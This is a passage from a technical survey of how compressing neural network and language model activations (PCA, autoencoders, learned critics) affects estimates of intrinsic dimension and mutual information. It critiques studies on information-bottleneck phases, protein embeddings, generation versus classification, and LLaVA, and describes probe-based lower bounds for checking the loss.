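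A related measure, the effective rank, is the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares. As *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out, it can disagree with the participation ratio when there are many small variances, because the effective rank gives these more weight. Suppose one component has a variance of 100 and a hundred others have a variance of 1 each. The participation ratio is 4, the effective rank is 20, and the 95% rule keeps 91 components. If a single component holds 97% of the variance, as in some language models, the participation ratio is at most 1.06, however the remaining variance is distributed.

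### Intrinsic dimension in language models

In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations in 28 open models, using the Levina–Bickel estimator, TwoNN and GRIDE. They used the activations at the last token of multiple-choice questions and simple synthetic tasks. Most estimates lay between 5 and 37, although the vectors had 768 to 4,096 coordinates. In the feed-forward outputs, the estimate typically rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. In the residual stream it changed more gradually. The Levina–Bickel formula printed in the paper omits the inverse.

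*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) reports similarly low values for six smaller models, between 1 and 3% of the ambient dimension. It describes the pattern across layers as an hourglass, which would be narrow in the middle, whereas most other studies describe a hump.

#### Can the dimension rise between layers?

Schulte and Rügamer prove that the rise in early and middle layers cannot be a rise in intrinsic dimension. Nearly all network layers are Lipschitz, meaning that they stretch distances by at most a fixed factor L. (Standard attention is Lipschitz only for bounded inputs.) Such a layer maps everything within a distance r of a point to within Lr of the point's image, so the region within Lr of the image has at least as much probability as the region within r of the original point. Because L is fixed, it doesn't affect how fast these probabilities fall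 as r shrinks, so the probability around the image falls no faster than the probability around the original point. Intrinsic dimension measures how fast this probability falls, so a layer cannot increase it.

The exact intrinsic dimension is even less informative for language models. There are countably many finite texts, so the possible activations at each layer form a countable set, which has intrinsic dimension zero.

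Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 text prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B to find out what the estimates measure. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which moved their ratios towards one and raised the estimates. The estimates also rose and fell with the entropy of the variance shares. They conclude that the estimates reflect how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions.

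The dimension estimates can still be meaningful despite the theorem. A layer can enlarge fine structure until it is visible at the distances between samples, which can raise the dimension at that scale. A mutual information estimator works at the same scale. But the estimated dimension describes the geometry only at that scale and does not give the number of coordinates in a lossless code.

#### The choice of sample and scale

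Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, show how strongly the scale affects the estimated dimension. They ran GRIDE on 10,000 activations of Qwen3-8B, each from a text cut off at a chosen word, and compared the distances from each activation to its 64th and 128th nearest neighbours. Texts ending in nouns had a higher estimated dimension than texts ending in prepositions. But when both groups had 25 different final words, with 400 texts per word, prepositions had the higher estimated dimension.

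The number of samples per word explains this. Activations for the same final word form a cluster. With 400 samples per word, an activation's 128 nearest neighbours usually all belong to its own cluster, so GRIDE measures how one word varies between contexts. The original noun sample had over 2,600 different words, or about four samples each, so most neighbours were different nouns. The prepositions had only about 43 different words, or over 200 samples each on average. The first comparison therefore compared variation among different nouns with variation within single prepositions.

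For N samples spread evenly over n words, Osman and colleagues derive that the change begins at n = N/k, where k is the rank of the more distant neighbour. With 10,000 samples, it begins at 625 words for k = 16 and about 20 words for k = 512. The measured curves for Qwen3-8B changed at the predicted points, and other models behaved the same way.

Estimates also vary within a single model. *Less is More* (2025) applied TwoNN separately to the neighbourhood of each token and found that the estimates varied widely. Fine-tuning RoBERTa, an older language model, on a set of dialogues lowered the estimates for those dialogues by 1.19 standard deviations on average, but changed the estimates for Wikipedia and Reddit text by only about 0.1. An estimate of a layer's dimension therefore also depends on the texts used to compute it.

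*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) instead counts the directions along which a small change to the activation alters the model's prediction. This number grows with depth but stays far below the number of entries in the activation vector. It is closer to a task-relevant dimension, but the task is the model's own prediction, and a direction that affects this prediction need not carry information about another variable Y.

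### Rewriting a network without changing its function

The coordinates of the residual stream are partly arbitrary. In many models, one can rotate all the activations and adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate, without changing the function the model computes. A dimension that changes under such a rotation therefore cannot be a property of the function.

In August 2026, Karasan used this test in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*. Rotation does not change the variances along the principal components, so the participation ratio, the effective rank and the number of components kept under the 95% rule stay the same. Karasan did not test nearest-neighbour estimators, but their estimates also stay the same if they use straight-line distances, which rotation preserves.

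Rotating the activations can change the number of principal components chosen by parallel analysis, a common selection method. Parallel analysis shuffles each coordinate separately across the samples, which removes the correlations between coordinates, and keeps the leading components whose variance is higher than in the shuffled data. If all the variation is along one coordinate axis, shuffling leaves the variance unchanged, and parallel analysis keeps no components. If the data are rotated so that this direction is spread over several coordinates, shuffling divides the variance among them, and with enough samples parallel analysis keeps one component.

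Karasan tested this on activations from passages of up to 192 tokens. In a test with four models, a rotation changed the number of components for 1,141 of 1,200 passages, although the variances along the components stayed the same. Repeating the full procedure with a different random shuffle changed the number for only 74 of the 1,200. In the main experiment, which also standardised each coordinate, the number changed often but mostly by little. The median change was two components, compared with a typical count of 39.

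Standardising is sensitive to rotation because it divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Other rewrites that preserve the network's function can still change measures that are stable under rotation. For example, rescaling a single rectified linear neuron, as described earlier for PCA, changes variances and distances, and so can change any measure in this section that depends on them.

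### Why a low dimension does not justify a short code

Even if a stable, careful estimate of the activations' dimension is 10, a code of ten numbers could still lose all the mutual information with Y.

One reason is that nearest-neighbour estimates of intrinsic dimension mostly reflect the directions with the largest variance. Suppose X has 30 independent Gaussian coordinates. Ten have a variance of 100 and are unrelated to Y. The other 20 have a variance of 0.01, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with its own coordinate of Y. With 10,000 samples, the low-variance coordinates hardly affect the distances between neighbours, so TwoNN would return about 10 or slightly less, although the true intrinsic dimension is 30. PCA with ten components would keep the ten high-variance coordinates and lose all 24 bits that X and Y share.

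Even a correct estimate of the intrinsic dimension applies only to the best possible encoder. A lossless code may need up to twice as many numbers, as in the circle example, and a linear code may need many more if the data lie on a strongly curved surface. The intrinsic dimension also doesn't indicate which numbers to keep. Finding a suitable code length for estimating mutual information requires using Y.

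### Increasing the code length until the estimate stops rising

The protocol for critics described earlier includes lengthening the codes until the mutual information estimate stops rising. This step can also be used to measure dimension. Gulati and colleagues define the needed code length as the shortest one at which the estimate stops rising, within its error bars. The method works only if the critic can use everything in the codes, and a separable critic, which scores a pair by the dot product of the two codes, often cannot.

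#### Why separable critics overstate the dimension

For a single Gaussian pair (u, v) with correlation ρ, the best score is, up to a constant,

T(u,v) = ρ/(1 − ρ²) · uv − ρ²/(2(1 − ρ²)) · (u² + v²)

With ρ = 0.9, this is 4.74uv − 2.13u² − 2.13v². A dot product of one-number codes can produce the first term but not the two squared terms. Three-number codes can produce all three terms. If X has the code (2.18u, −2.13u², 1) and Y has the code (2.18v, 1, −2.13v²), their dot product is the correct score. Similarly, K + 2 numbers are enough for K pairs.

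In the experiments, K + 1 numbers were enough. Gulati and colleagues explain this for K = 1 by supposing that the encoders wrap u and v around circles. The dot product then depends on the angle between the two codes, and the estimate comes within about 0.04 bits of the true value. u and v contain all the shared information, so the extra numbers only compensate for the limits of the dot product.

The hybrid critic removes this limit because the small network it applies to the two codes can compute the squares itself. The encoders then need to supply only u and v.

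Gulati and colleagues compared the critics on vectors with 500 coordinates, drawing new samples at every training step. The first data set had four Gaussian pairs that shared 2 bits in total. The estimate stopped rising at four dimensions with the hybrid critic and at five with the separable one. In the second data set, each vector depended on a single number. The pairs of numbers formed eight overlapping clusters arranged in a ring, with a correlation of about 0.97 within each cluster. The hybrid critic needed one dimension, while the separable critic used about seven. They conjecture that the separable critic's dot product has to represent this distribution piece by piece. CCA gave the correct dimension only for the Gaussian pairs, and only when linear maps had produced the 500 coordinates.

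With its shorter codes, the hybrid critic also needed far fewer samples than the separable critic to estimate the mutual information accurately on the ring of clusters.

#### An estimate from one training run

Training a critic at every code length is slow, so Gulati and colleagues also propose a shortcut:

1. Train one hybrid critic with codes that are longer than necessary, such as 64 numbers, and stop when the held-out estimate peaks.
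2. Compute the cross-covariance matrix of the two codes.
3. Find its singular values σᵢ and report (Σ σᵢ)² / Σ σᵢ².

This is a participation ratio for the variation that the codes share. It equals 4 if four singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and 3.8 if the fourth is instead half as large as each of the other three. In the second case, squaring the singular values first would give 3.4, and the entropy version would give 3.9. Gulati and colleagues acknowledge that there is no prior reason to prefer one version.

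The result also depends on how the critic scales its codes. Suppose both encoders double their first number and the small network then halves those numbers. The scores and the mutual information stay the same, but the first singular value is four times as large. Two equal singular values then become 4 and 1, and the estimated dimension falls from 2 to 1.5. The cross-covariance captures only linear relationships between the codes, which the hybrid critic doesn't require. The shortcut therefore relies on training to produce codes that are evenly scaled and linearly correlated.

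In the synthetic tests, training did produce such codes. About 1,000 samples were enough for both the Gaussian pairs and the ring of clusters. The estimates became unreliable when the signal in each dimension was weak or there were too few samples for the number of dimensions.

Adding independent noise to all 500 coordinates lowered the mutual information but did not change the code length at which the estimate stopped rising. In a comparison with 16,384 samples, the Levina–Bickel estimator and TwoNN were also correct without noise, but with noise their estimates rose towards the ambient dimension. The higher estimates correctly reflect the noise in X, but a code for estimating mutual information does not need to keep that noise.

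#### Pendulums and magnets

Gulati and colleagues then used videos of pendulums, with two successive frames as X and the next two as Y. A single pendulum has two degrees of freedom, an angle and a speed, and a double pendulum has four. With enough samples, the shortcut recovered the correct number of degrees of freedom for each pendulum from the pixels.

This test required a different stopping rule. The frames share so much information that InfoNCE came close to its ceiling, which is 8 bits for batches of 256, and the held-out estimate could peak long after reaching it. Gulati and colleagues therefore stopped training when the estimate first reached a fixed fraction of its maximum. Longer training could slowly inflate the dimension, but the result was similar for a broad range of fractions.

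The other physical system was the Ising model, a simulated magnet made of a grid of spins that each point up or down. X was one half of the grid and Y was the other. At low temperatures, where most spins point the same way, the estimated dimension was about 1. It rose near the temperature at which the magnet loses its order, and the results for grids of different sizes followed the scaling law that physicists expect. This is evidence that the estimate tracks a real structure, but the exact dimension isn't known, so the estimate can't be checked against it.

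The tests did not include language model activations. The Gaussian tests also divided the mutual information equally among the shared dimensions, which makes it easy to see where the estimate stops rising.

### What a plateau can hide

The estimate can appear to level off too early when some shared dimensions are much weaker than others. Suppose X and Y share one Gaussian pair with a correlation of 0.9 and 200 pairs with a correlation of 0.1. The strong pair contributes 1.2 bits, and the weak pairs contribute 0.007 bits each, or 1.45 bits in total. Increasing the code length from one number to eleven raises the true mutual information of the best linear codes by only 0.07 bits. With an error bar of 0.1 bits, the curve looks flat after the first number, although more than half of the mutual information is still missing.

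An encoder may be unable to find the weak pairs if it has too few samples. For Gaussian vectors with 4,000 coordinates each, CCA needs roughly 9,000 samples to distinguish a pair with a correlation of 0.9 from chance correlations, and roughly 400,000 for a pair with a correlation of 0.1. With fewer samples, longer codes mostly add chance correlations, which do not raise the estimate on new data. The curve is then flat because there are too few samples, not because the codes already contain all the dependence.

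The estimator can also flatten the curve. InfoNCE levels off near its ceiling. The KSG estimator tends to return lower values as codes get longer, so a larger estimation error can cancel the real gain from an extra dimension. The estimate may even peak and fall while the true mutual information of the codes is still rising.

A plateau along principal components is weaker evidence that further dimensions add nothing than a plateau from encoders trained on both variables. For Gaussian data, CCA adds pairs in order of strength, so if one pair contributes nothing, neither does any later pair. With principal components, a later component can add information even when earlier ones add none. In the example with ten signs, the true mutual information is zero when the code keeps one to nine components and one bit when it keeps all ten. A researcher who stopped at nine would wrongly conclude that X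 and Y are independent.

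## What has been measured in neural networks this way

Researchers who estimate mutual information in trained networks have mostly decided in advance how long the code should be or what share of the variance it should keep, instead of lengthening it until the estimate stops rising. Their results therefore depend on which information the code keeps.

### Do networks first fit and then compress?

In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby proposed that training has two phases. In the fitting phase, a layer T gains information about both the input X and the label Y. In the compression phase, I(X;T) falls while I(T;Y) keeps growing. "Compression" here means that the network discards information about its inputs, not that a researcher shortens the vectors. They conjectured that the compression phase explains why trained networks do well on new data.

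Their estimates came from binning, and Goldfeld and colleagues later found that such estimates track clustering. Testing the idea on larger networks requires estimating mutual information for long, noisy vectors, which two studies did by compressing the vectors into short codes.

#### Three or five components

Greenewald and colleagues first tested the small network from the 2017 work, which classifies inputs of 12 numbers. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0025 or 0.01 to every neuron and passed each of 256 inputs through the network 40 times. They then estimated I(X;T) with three principal components, with five, and without PCA. Both compressed estimates showed the same trends as the uncompressed one. This is direct evidence that PCA did no serious harm, but the layers have at most 12 neurons, so five components leave out at most seven directions.

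They then trained a convolutional network, whose first layer outputs over 12,000 numbers, on MNIST and estimated I(X;T) from 10,000 samples, again with three or five components. The estimates changed little over 128 epochs. This time there was no uncompressed estimate to compare them with.

Greenewald and colleagues cite two results as reassuring. First, the estimates satisfied the data processing inequality from layer to layer. A violation would have revealed a problem, but estimates can satisfy the inequality even when each code loses most of the information. Second, the estimates, especially for deeper layers, stayed well below ln 10,000 = 9.2 nats, the value for a layer that distinguishes every image. The team attributes this to the reduction in dimension. But if the full layer does distinguish every image, the shortfall is just a compression gap.

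If the activations for two images typically differ by 0.5 in each of 1,000 coordinates, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the two vectors are about 16 units apart, or 158 times the noise level. The noise then almost never makes one image look like another, and I(X;T) stays at 9.2 nats as long as this holds. A three-number code separates the images less well, so its mutual information can be lower and can change during training even when the layer's does not.

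#### Four-number codes

Butakov and colleagues trained another MNIST classifier, with three convolutional and two fully connected layers, on 50,000 images for 300 epochs. They used an autoencoder to reduce each image to four numbers, and PCA to reduce each layer's output to four. They chose PCA for the layers because it was faster than an autoencoder and not much worse in this case. To keep mutual information finite, they multiplied the activations by random factors close to 1. They then estimated it with the weighted nearest-neighbour method that had done best in their tests on synthetic data.

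The estimated I(X;T) rose and fell several times, and the number of phases seemed to differ between layers. The first switch from rising to falling coincided with a faster drop in the network's loss. The estimates showed no clear large compression phase. Butakov and colleagues suggest that the phases reflect different regimes of learning, but they stress that this needs more evidence.

Four numbers may be too few to detect a compression phase. Butakov and colleagues cite an estimate that MNIST images have an intrinsic dimension of 12 or 13, and they suggest that 3 to 10 numbers are enough for the main features. But a network that compresses its inputs would presumably discard minor features first. If C is the four-number code of an image X, and T is the layer's activations, the compression gap is I(X;T|C), the information T carries about X beyond what C captures. If the network gradually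 loses minor features, only this term falls, and an estimate based on C would miss the change.

The plots include 95% confidence intervals, but these cover only the estimation error on the codes. The PCA bound described earlier doesn't apply because it assumes added noise of equal variance in every direction. Butakov and colleagues derive an entropy inequality for multiplicative noise, but they give no numerical limit on the information lost to compression in this network.

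#### How a fixed code length can create or hide a phase

PCA ranks directions by variance, and training can move variance from one direction to another. Suppose a layer carries eight independent Gaussian features of the input, each in its own direction, with added noise of variance 1. A feature with variance v contributes ½ log₂(1 + v) bits, which is 2 bits for a variance of 15, 1.5 bits for 7 and 1 bit for 3. During training, the variances of four features shrink and those of the other four grow, at rates that keep the total information at 12 bits.

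| Stage of training | Variance of features 1–4 | Variance of features 5–8 | Information in the layer | Four components, refitted at each stage | Four components, fitted once at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 15 | 3 | 12 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| Middle | 7 | 7 | 12 bits | 6 bits | 6 bits |
| Late | 3 | 15 | 12 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |

When the components are refitted, the code shows a compression phase followed by a fitting phase, although the layer's information never changes. When they are fitted only once, the code shows one long compression phase. Butakov and colleagues do not specify which they did when describing their algorithm.

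The same code can also fail to show a real phase of information loss. If features 1–4 keep their variance of 15 while the network loses features 5–8 completely, the layer's information falls from 12 to 8 bits, but the four-number code has 8 bits throughout.

Multiplicative noise doesn't solve the problem. If each feature has its own neuron, shrinking a feature also shrinks its noise, so the feature loses no information, but PCA may still drop it.

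PCA could therefore have caused both the several phases that Butakov and colleagues observed and the flat curves and lack of a large phase that Greenewald and colleagues found. Neither study settles the dispute. For small networks, Nothnagel and Geiger's experiments with binary activations are more informative because they need no added noise.

### Interacting proteins

Protein language models learn from amino-acid sequences much as ordinary language models learn from text. Gowri and colleagues asked whether the embeddings of one such model, ProtTrans5, contain information about which proteins interact. They took thousands of known interacting pairs from a database, some made up of a ligand and its receptor and others of a kinase (an enzyme that modifies other proteins) and its target. Their method, latent mutual information, reduced each embedding from 1,024 numbers to eight. To save computation,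 they ran the KSG estimator on batches of 1,000 pairs and averaged the results.

The estimates were about 2.8 bits for ligand–receptor pairs and 0.8 bits for kinase–target pairs, both well below the 8.2-bit KSG ceiling for 1,000 samples. Randomly shuffling the partners reduced the average estimate to less than 0.05 bits over 20 shuffles. MINE, applied to the uncompressed embeddings, detected no dependence for either type of pair.

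Compression cannot create dependence, and the shuffling test makes a general upward bias unlikely, so the embeddings of interacting proteins are almost certainly dependent. But this alone doesn't show that the model has learned anything about interactions. If every protein has its own embedding, the embedding identifies the protein, and the true mutual information between partners' embeddings over a list of pairs equals the mutual information between their names. For example, if each of 500 ligands binds four of 500 receptors, and each receptor binds four ligands, the mutual information between the names is log₂(500/4) ≈ 7 bits. It would be the same if each protein's embedding were a different set of random numbers.

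The estimates therefore measure how much of the dependence the encoders captured and KSG detected. Some of this measured dependence may come from memorising particular proteins. The method splits the pairs at random, so a protein with many partners can appear in both the training and estimation halves. Shuffling doesn't reveal memorisation, because it destroys both memorised and general patterns.

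Gowri and colleagues got better evidence from a prediction test. They held out 170 proteins and used a modified KSG estimator to score all 28,900 possible pairs. The score estimates how much more often a pair occurs than it would under independence. Over 20 random choices of held-out proteins, the area under the ROC curve averaged 0.87 for one type of interaction and 0.74 for the other. Random guessing would give 0.5. The encoders had not been trained on these proteins, so the embeddings must contain some general information about interactions.

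The paper reports scores of 0.87 for kinase–target pairs and 0.74 for ligand–receptor pairs, but then concludes that ligand–receptor interactions were predicted better, in line with the mutual information estimates. One of these statements must be wrong, so it is unclear which type was easier to predict. The prediction test supports the ranking of 2.8 over 0.8 bits if the two scores were swapped, and contradicts it if they were not.

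Compression could also have produced that ranking. If the dependence between kinases and their targets spans more than eight dimensions, or lies in weaker directions, their estimated mutual information would be lower even if the true values were equal.

### Generating an answer or classifying it

A language model can answer a multiple-choice question by generating the answer, or a small classifier can predict the answer from a single vector that summarises the text. *Predicting Through Generation* (Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues, 2025) argues that generation is better because it retains more mutual information with the correct answer. The single vector is computed from all the token vectors, either as their average or as the vector of one special token, so by the data processing inequality it cannot contain more information about the answer than they do together. The inequality allows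 the two amounts to be equal, so it does not prove the paper's claim that generation preserves strictly more information.

Kowsher and colleagues trained separate models for classification, ordinary generation and their own method, PredGen, which adds an output module and changes the training. They used MINE to estimate mutual information in each model. For the classifier, they gave MINE the single summary vector. For the other two, they first used PCA to reduce the vectors of all the tokens to two, each a weighted sum of the originals. PredGen had the highest estimates on all the data sets shown.

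This reduces the number of vectors but not their length. In the smallest model they tested, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, each vector has 4,096 coordinates, so the code has 8,192 numbers. That is far beyond the range in which MINE worked in the tests by Gowri and colleagues.

In an appendix, Kowsher and colleagues varied the number of components. On OpenBookQA, a set of four-choice science questions, the estimate rose from 0.593 with one component to 0.661 with ten. It levelled off at about 10 to 12 components, with similar results on other data sets. The main comparison used two components, so its estimates are below the plateau. The plateau may come from the estimator, since ten components already contain over 40,000 numbers.

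Accuracy gives a rough check on these estimates. PredGen answered at least 78.9% of these questions correctly with every model and fine-tuning method. If the four answers are equally common, Fano's inequality implies at least 0.64 nats of mutual information. If the estimates are in nats, the one-component estimate is below this minimum and the plateau is barely above it.

PCA is unlikely to have produced the main finding, because it removes information only from the two generating models, which puts them at a disadvantage. A weakness of the comparison is that the experiment uses models with different training, whereas the theorem concerns a summary and the full set of vectors from the same model. PredGen was also the most accurate, averaging 79.7% in one set of tests, compared with 76.6% for ordinary generation and 73.5% for classification. Its activations may therefore contain more information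 about the answer because it learned the tasks better, rather than because it avoids summarising the text in one vector.

### Images and questions in LLaVA

Wu and colleagues studied two versions of LLaVA on six types of question about photographs, with at least 900 correctly answered questions per type. At each layer, they averaged the image token vectors into one vector and the question token vectors into another. They kept the components with 95% of the variance and applied normalising flows and Gaussian formulas. They divided the information about the answer into four parts: information in both vectors, information only in the image vector, information only in the question vector, and information available only from the two together.

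Wu and colleagues report an average total of 22.3 bits of information at the last layer of LLaVA-1.5. Of this, 18.1 bits, which they give as about 82%, were only in the question vector. Information found only in the image vector was highest in the first layers, while information found only in the question vector rose steeply from about layer 19. They conclude that the model translates visual evidence into its language representation.

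In LLaVA's usual prompt, the image comes before the question, and information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones. Question tokens can therefore contain information from the image, while the image vector is the same whatever the question asks. A large share for the question vector is expected, so the 82% doesn't mean that the model mostly ignores the image.

#### What averaging and PCA could remove

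Averaging probably harms the image vector more than the question vector, because a question has far fewer tokens and averaging weakens each one less. LLaVA-1.5 represents an image by 576 tokens. If the relevant object covers six of them, a feature carried by those six has about 1% of its original strength in the average, and about 0.01% of its variance. PCA would then probably discard it, which alone could make the image vector look uninformative.

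Wu and colleagues report that taking the maximum over tokens instead of the average, or weighting the question tokens by attention, changed the magnitudes of their estimates slightly but not their conclusions. They also repeated the analysis with 16, 32 and 64 components, which hold about 90 to 98% of the variance. The order of the parts at the last layer and the depth of the turning points stayed the same, but they don't give the estimates for each number of components. This test can't establish their suggestion that PCA mainly removes redundant noise, because all three codes lack any signal outside the first 64 components.

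The two versions of LLaVA also gave similar curves, with average correlations across layers between 0.93 and 0.98 for the four parts. But the activations from both versions went through the same averaging and PCA, so a shared bias would produce the same agreement.

#### Problems with the estimates themselves

The totals are too high to be information about an answer. Wu and colleagues define Y as a discrete label in the main text, but 22.3 bits would require at least five million possible answers. In an appendix, they instead define Y as a logit, the model's raw score for the correct answer. For a single number such as a logit, the Gaussian formula gives 22.3 bits only if R² is within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of 1, which is implausible for averaged and shortened activations.

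The appendix also describes flows that transform the activations and Y together. The theorem that Wu and colleagues rely on applies only when each variable is transformed separately, and transforming them together can change their mutual information. For example, if X and Y are jointly Gaussian with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, then X + Y and X − Y are independent.

The division into parts also has inconsistencies. Wu and colleagues define the shared part as the smaller of the two vectors' separate amounts of information, so the unique part of the vector with less information must be zero. In their table for LLaVA-1.5, both unique parts are above zero for five of the six question types. The abstract reports that the part available only from both vectors together is below 2%, but the table gives 1.28 of 22.28 bits, or 5.7%.

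Wu and colleagues themselves advise caution about the absolute values and consider the ordering more reliable.

#### Blocking attention to the image

A test of the translation hypothesis blocked attention from question tokens to image tokens at every layer of LLaVA-1.6. If most of the question vector's information had come from the image by this route, the part found only in the question vector should have fallen sharply. Instead, it changed by between −3.3% and +9.5%, rising for three of the six question types.

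Wu and colleagues had predicted that the image-only part, the jointly available part and the total would all increase. All three did for two question types, and the team attributes the other results to compensation or to redundancy between image and question. But later layers cannot restore image information to the question tokens if it never reaches them. A simpler explanation is that most of the estimate reflects the question's own text. Many such questions name the possible answers, as in "Is the car red or blue?" If there are 128 equally common answers and each question names two of them, the question alone provides 6 of the 7 bits needed to identify the answer, or 86%.

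### What the studies disclose about code length

| Study | Code for each variable | Comparison with other lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Greenewald and colleagues, small network | 3 or 5 numbers for the layer | Uncompressed layer, with similar trends |
| Greenewald and colleagues, MNIST | 3 or 5 numbers for the layer | Only 3 against 5 |
| Butakov and colleagues, MNIST | 4 numbers for the image, 4 for the layer | None for this network |
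| Gowri and colleagues, proteins | 8 numbers for each protein | None for these data |
| Kowsher and colleagues | 2 vectors for the text | Estimates level off at 10 to 12 vectors |
| Wu and colleagues | Components with 95% of the variance | 16, 32 and 64 components, without estimates |

Wu and colleagues report how much variance their codes keep, but Greenewald and colleagues and Butakov and colleagues do not report this for their networks. The variance kept is also a poor guide to how much information was lost, as the PCA examples showed. The comparison with an uncompressed layer is the most informative entry in the table, but it was possible only because the layers were so small that they hardly needed compression.

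## How to check whether compression removed the dependence

Checking how much information compression has removed requires evidence beyond the codes, such as the full activations or a signal of known strength.

### Why the loss goes unnoticed

Reconstruction error and explained variance depend on X alone, so both can look excellent when a code has lost all information about Y, as in the earlier PCA examples. A code that explains more variance can even perform worse. In *ReSAE* (2026), a new kind of sparse autoencoder explained less variance than the ordinary kind, but its reconstructions preserved the model's predictions better when they replaced the activations of several layers at once.

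Narrow error bars and agreement between runs don't show that compression preserved the dependence either. In the three-variable example, PCA drops X₂ every time, so a hundred runs would all give about 0 bits instead of 1.2. More samples would only narrow the error bar around the wrong value. Subsampling and extrapolating to unlimited data has the same limitation, because it corrects only the estimate for the codes.

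Shuffling one variable, as in the protein study, tests only for false dependence. An estimate clearly above the shuffled ones is strong evidence that X and Y are dependent. But if the real and shuffled estimates are both near zero, either X and Y are independent or the encoder has lost the dependence, and shuffling cannot distinguish these cases.

Song and Ermon propose three further tests, based on properties of true mutual information:

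- The estimate should be zero for independent variables.
- It should not rise when X or Y is processed, and adding a processed copy of a variable to the original should not change it.
- It should double for two independent copies of the same pair.

They call these conditions necessary "but obviously not sufficient". A method that always returns zero meets all three, and so would a code that has lost all the information. *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information* (2025) applies such tests to estimators that first compress images with autoencoders, and *MIST* (2025) applies them after PCA. In the *MIST* tests, the two variables are an image and part of that image, so an encoder is unlikely to lose what they share.

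### A lower bound from a probe on the full activations

When Y is a label, a probe can show that an estimate is too low. Let q(y|x) be the probability that the probe assigns to label y for activation x. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log q(y|x) over new samples. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split this average into two parts:

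cross-entropy = H(Y|X) + average divergence of q from the true probabilities

The divergence is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least H(Y|X). Subtracting both from H(Y) gives

I(X;Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy

For example, a balanced binary label has an entropy of 1 bit. If a probe has a cross-entropy of 0.2 bits on new samples, the activations share at least 0.8 bits with the label, so an estimate of 0.3 bits from the codes is too low.

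The bound holds exactly for the true cross-entropy, but estimating this average from a finite test set adds sampling error. Suppose the probe's probabilities stay between 1% and 99%, so that no prediction has a loss above 6.6 bits. By Hoeffding's inequality (a standard limit on the error of an average), with 5,000 independent test samples, the true cross-entropy is at most 0.14 bits above the measured one, with 99% confidence. The activations then share at least 0.66 bits with the label, whatever the distribution. This is compatible with McAllester and Stratos's limit on guaranteed lower bounds, which is far above one bit for a sample of this size.

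The calculation assumes that H(Y) is known, which is true when the researcher balances the classes. If the label has few values, the researcher can estimate H(Y) almost exactly from the observed frequencies. If it has too many values for that, the researcher must estimate both entropies with models, and McAllester and Stratos point out that the difference of two cross-entropies is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

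A poor probe weakens the bound, but the bound still holds. The bound can be negative when the model's error exceeds the true information, as *ML-PWS* (2025) explains for a similar bound on the mutual information between time series. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex. Complexity is not a problem here, because mutual information includes anything that a function of the activations can predict. Many interpretability researchers reasonably prefer simple probes because they want to know what the network has made explicit, and a complex probe might learn the task itself.

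A low estimate can come from compression or from the estimator, and a probe on the code helps show which. If that probe also gives a bound of 0.8 bits, the code has kept the information and the estimator caused the low estimate. If it gives 0.3 bits, compression is the more likely cause, though a better probe might find more information in the code.

Researchers already use probe losses in this way outside the study of compression. Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction*, estimate mutual information from a classifier's loss to test whether a system's observable behaviour reveals secret data. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) handles labels with several parts by training one probe per part, giving each probe the earlier parts as extra input, and summing the losses.

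If Y is another long activation vector, you can first turn it into a label, for example by grouping its values into 100 clusters. The label is a function of Y, so by the data processing inequality, any lower bound on the label's mutual information with X is also a lower bound on I(X;Y).

### Adding the discarded part back

For a code Z and a discarded part R, the compression gap is I(R;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|Z,R). With PCA, R consists of the discarded components. With an autoencoder, it can be the difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The estimated gap is the cross-entropy of a probe trained on Z alone minus that of a probe trained on Z and R together.

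*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) developed this procedure to measure what a layer of a language model contains about a word's part of speech beyond what the word's input embedding contains. The first probe receives the embedding plus a vector of zeros, and the second receives the embedding plus the layer's activation. For the second contextual layer of ELMo, an older language model, the difference between their scores was 0.20 bits. Comparing a probe on the layer alone with a probe on the embedding alone gave a difference of only 0.16 bits, because the layer had made some of the embedding's information harder to read. When the procedure is used to test a code, Z replaces the embedding and R replaces the layer's activation.

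The test must probe both parts together, because testing R alone would miss a dependence like the one in the xor example. The probe must also be nonlinear, since a linear probe cannot compute xor. Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes, which would have missed such a dependence.

The estimated gap can be too high or too low, because both probes have errors. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's activations with a control that is a function of those activations, so BERT cannot have less information than the control. Yet BERT's estimate for part of speech was higher in only five of eleven languages. Adding R can also lower the estimate, because R may add thousands of inputs and make the second probe overfit. Repeating the test with R shuffled across samples shows how much the extra inputs alone worsen the second probe. The first probe is easier to trust when the code is short, because a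 few numbers are easier to model well than thousands.

#### Two tests that found no loss

*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) compares difference-of-means probes on the first 64 principal components with the same probes on the full vectors and finds no meaningful difference. These probes project activations onto the line between the two class averages and make poor use of low-variance directions. Suppose the class averages differ by 1 along a direction with a standard deviation of 10, and by 0.5 along another with a standard deviation of 0.1. For Gaussian data, the second direction alone allows 99% accuracy, but a difference-of-means probe on both reaches only about 52%. Removing the second direction would hardly change the probe's accuracy.

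The paper attributes its result to the small variance of the later components, noting that the 64th explains well below 1% of the total. But 4,000 more components at 0.01% each would together explain 40%, and even components that explain very little variance in total could encode a label.

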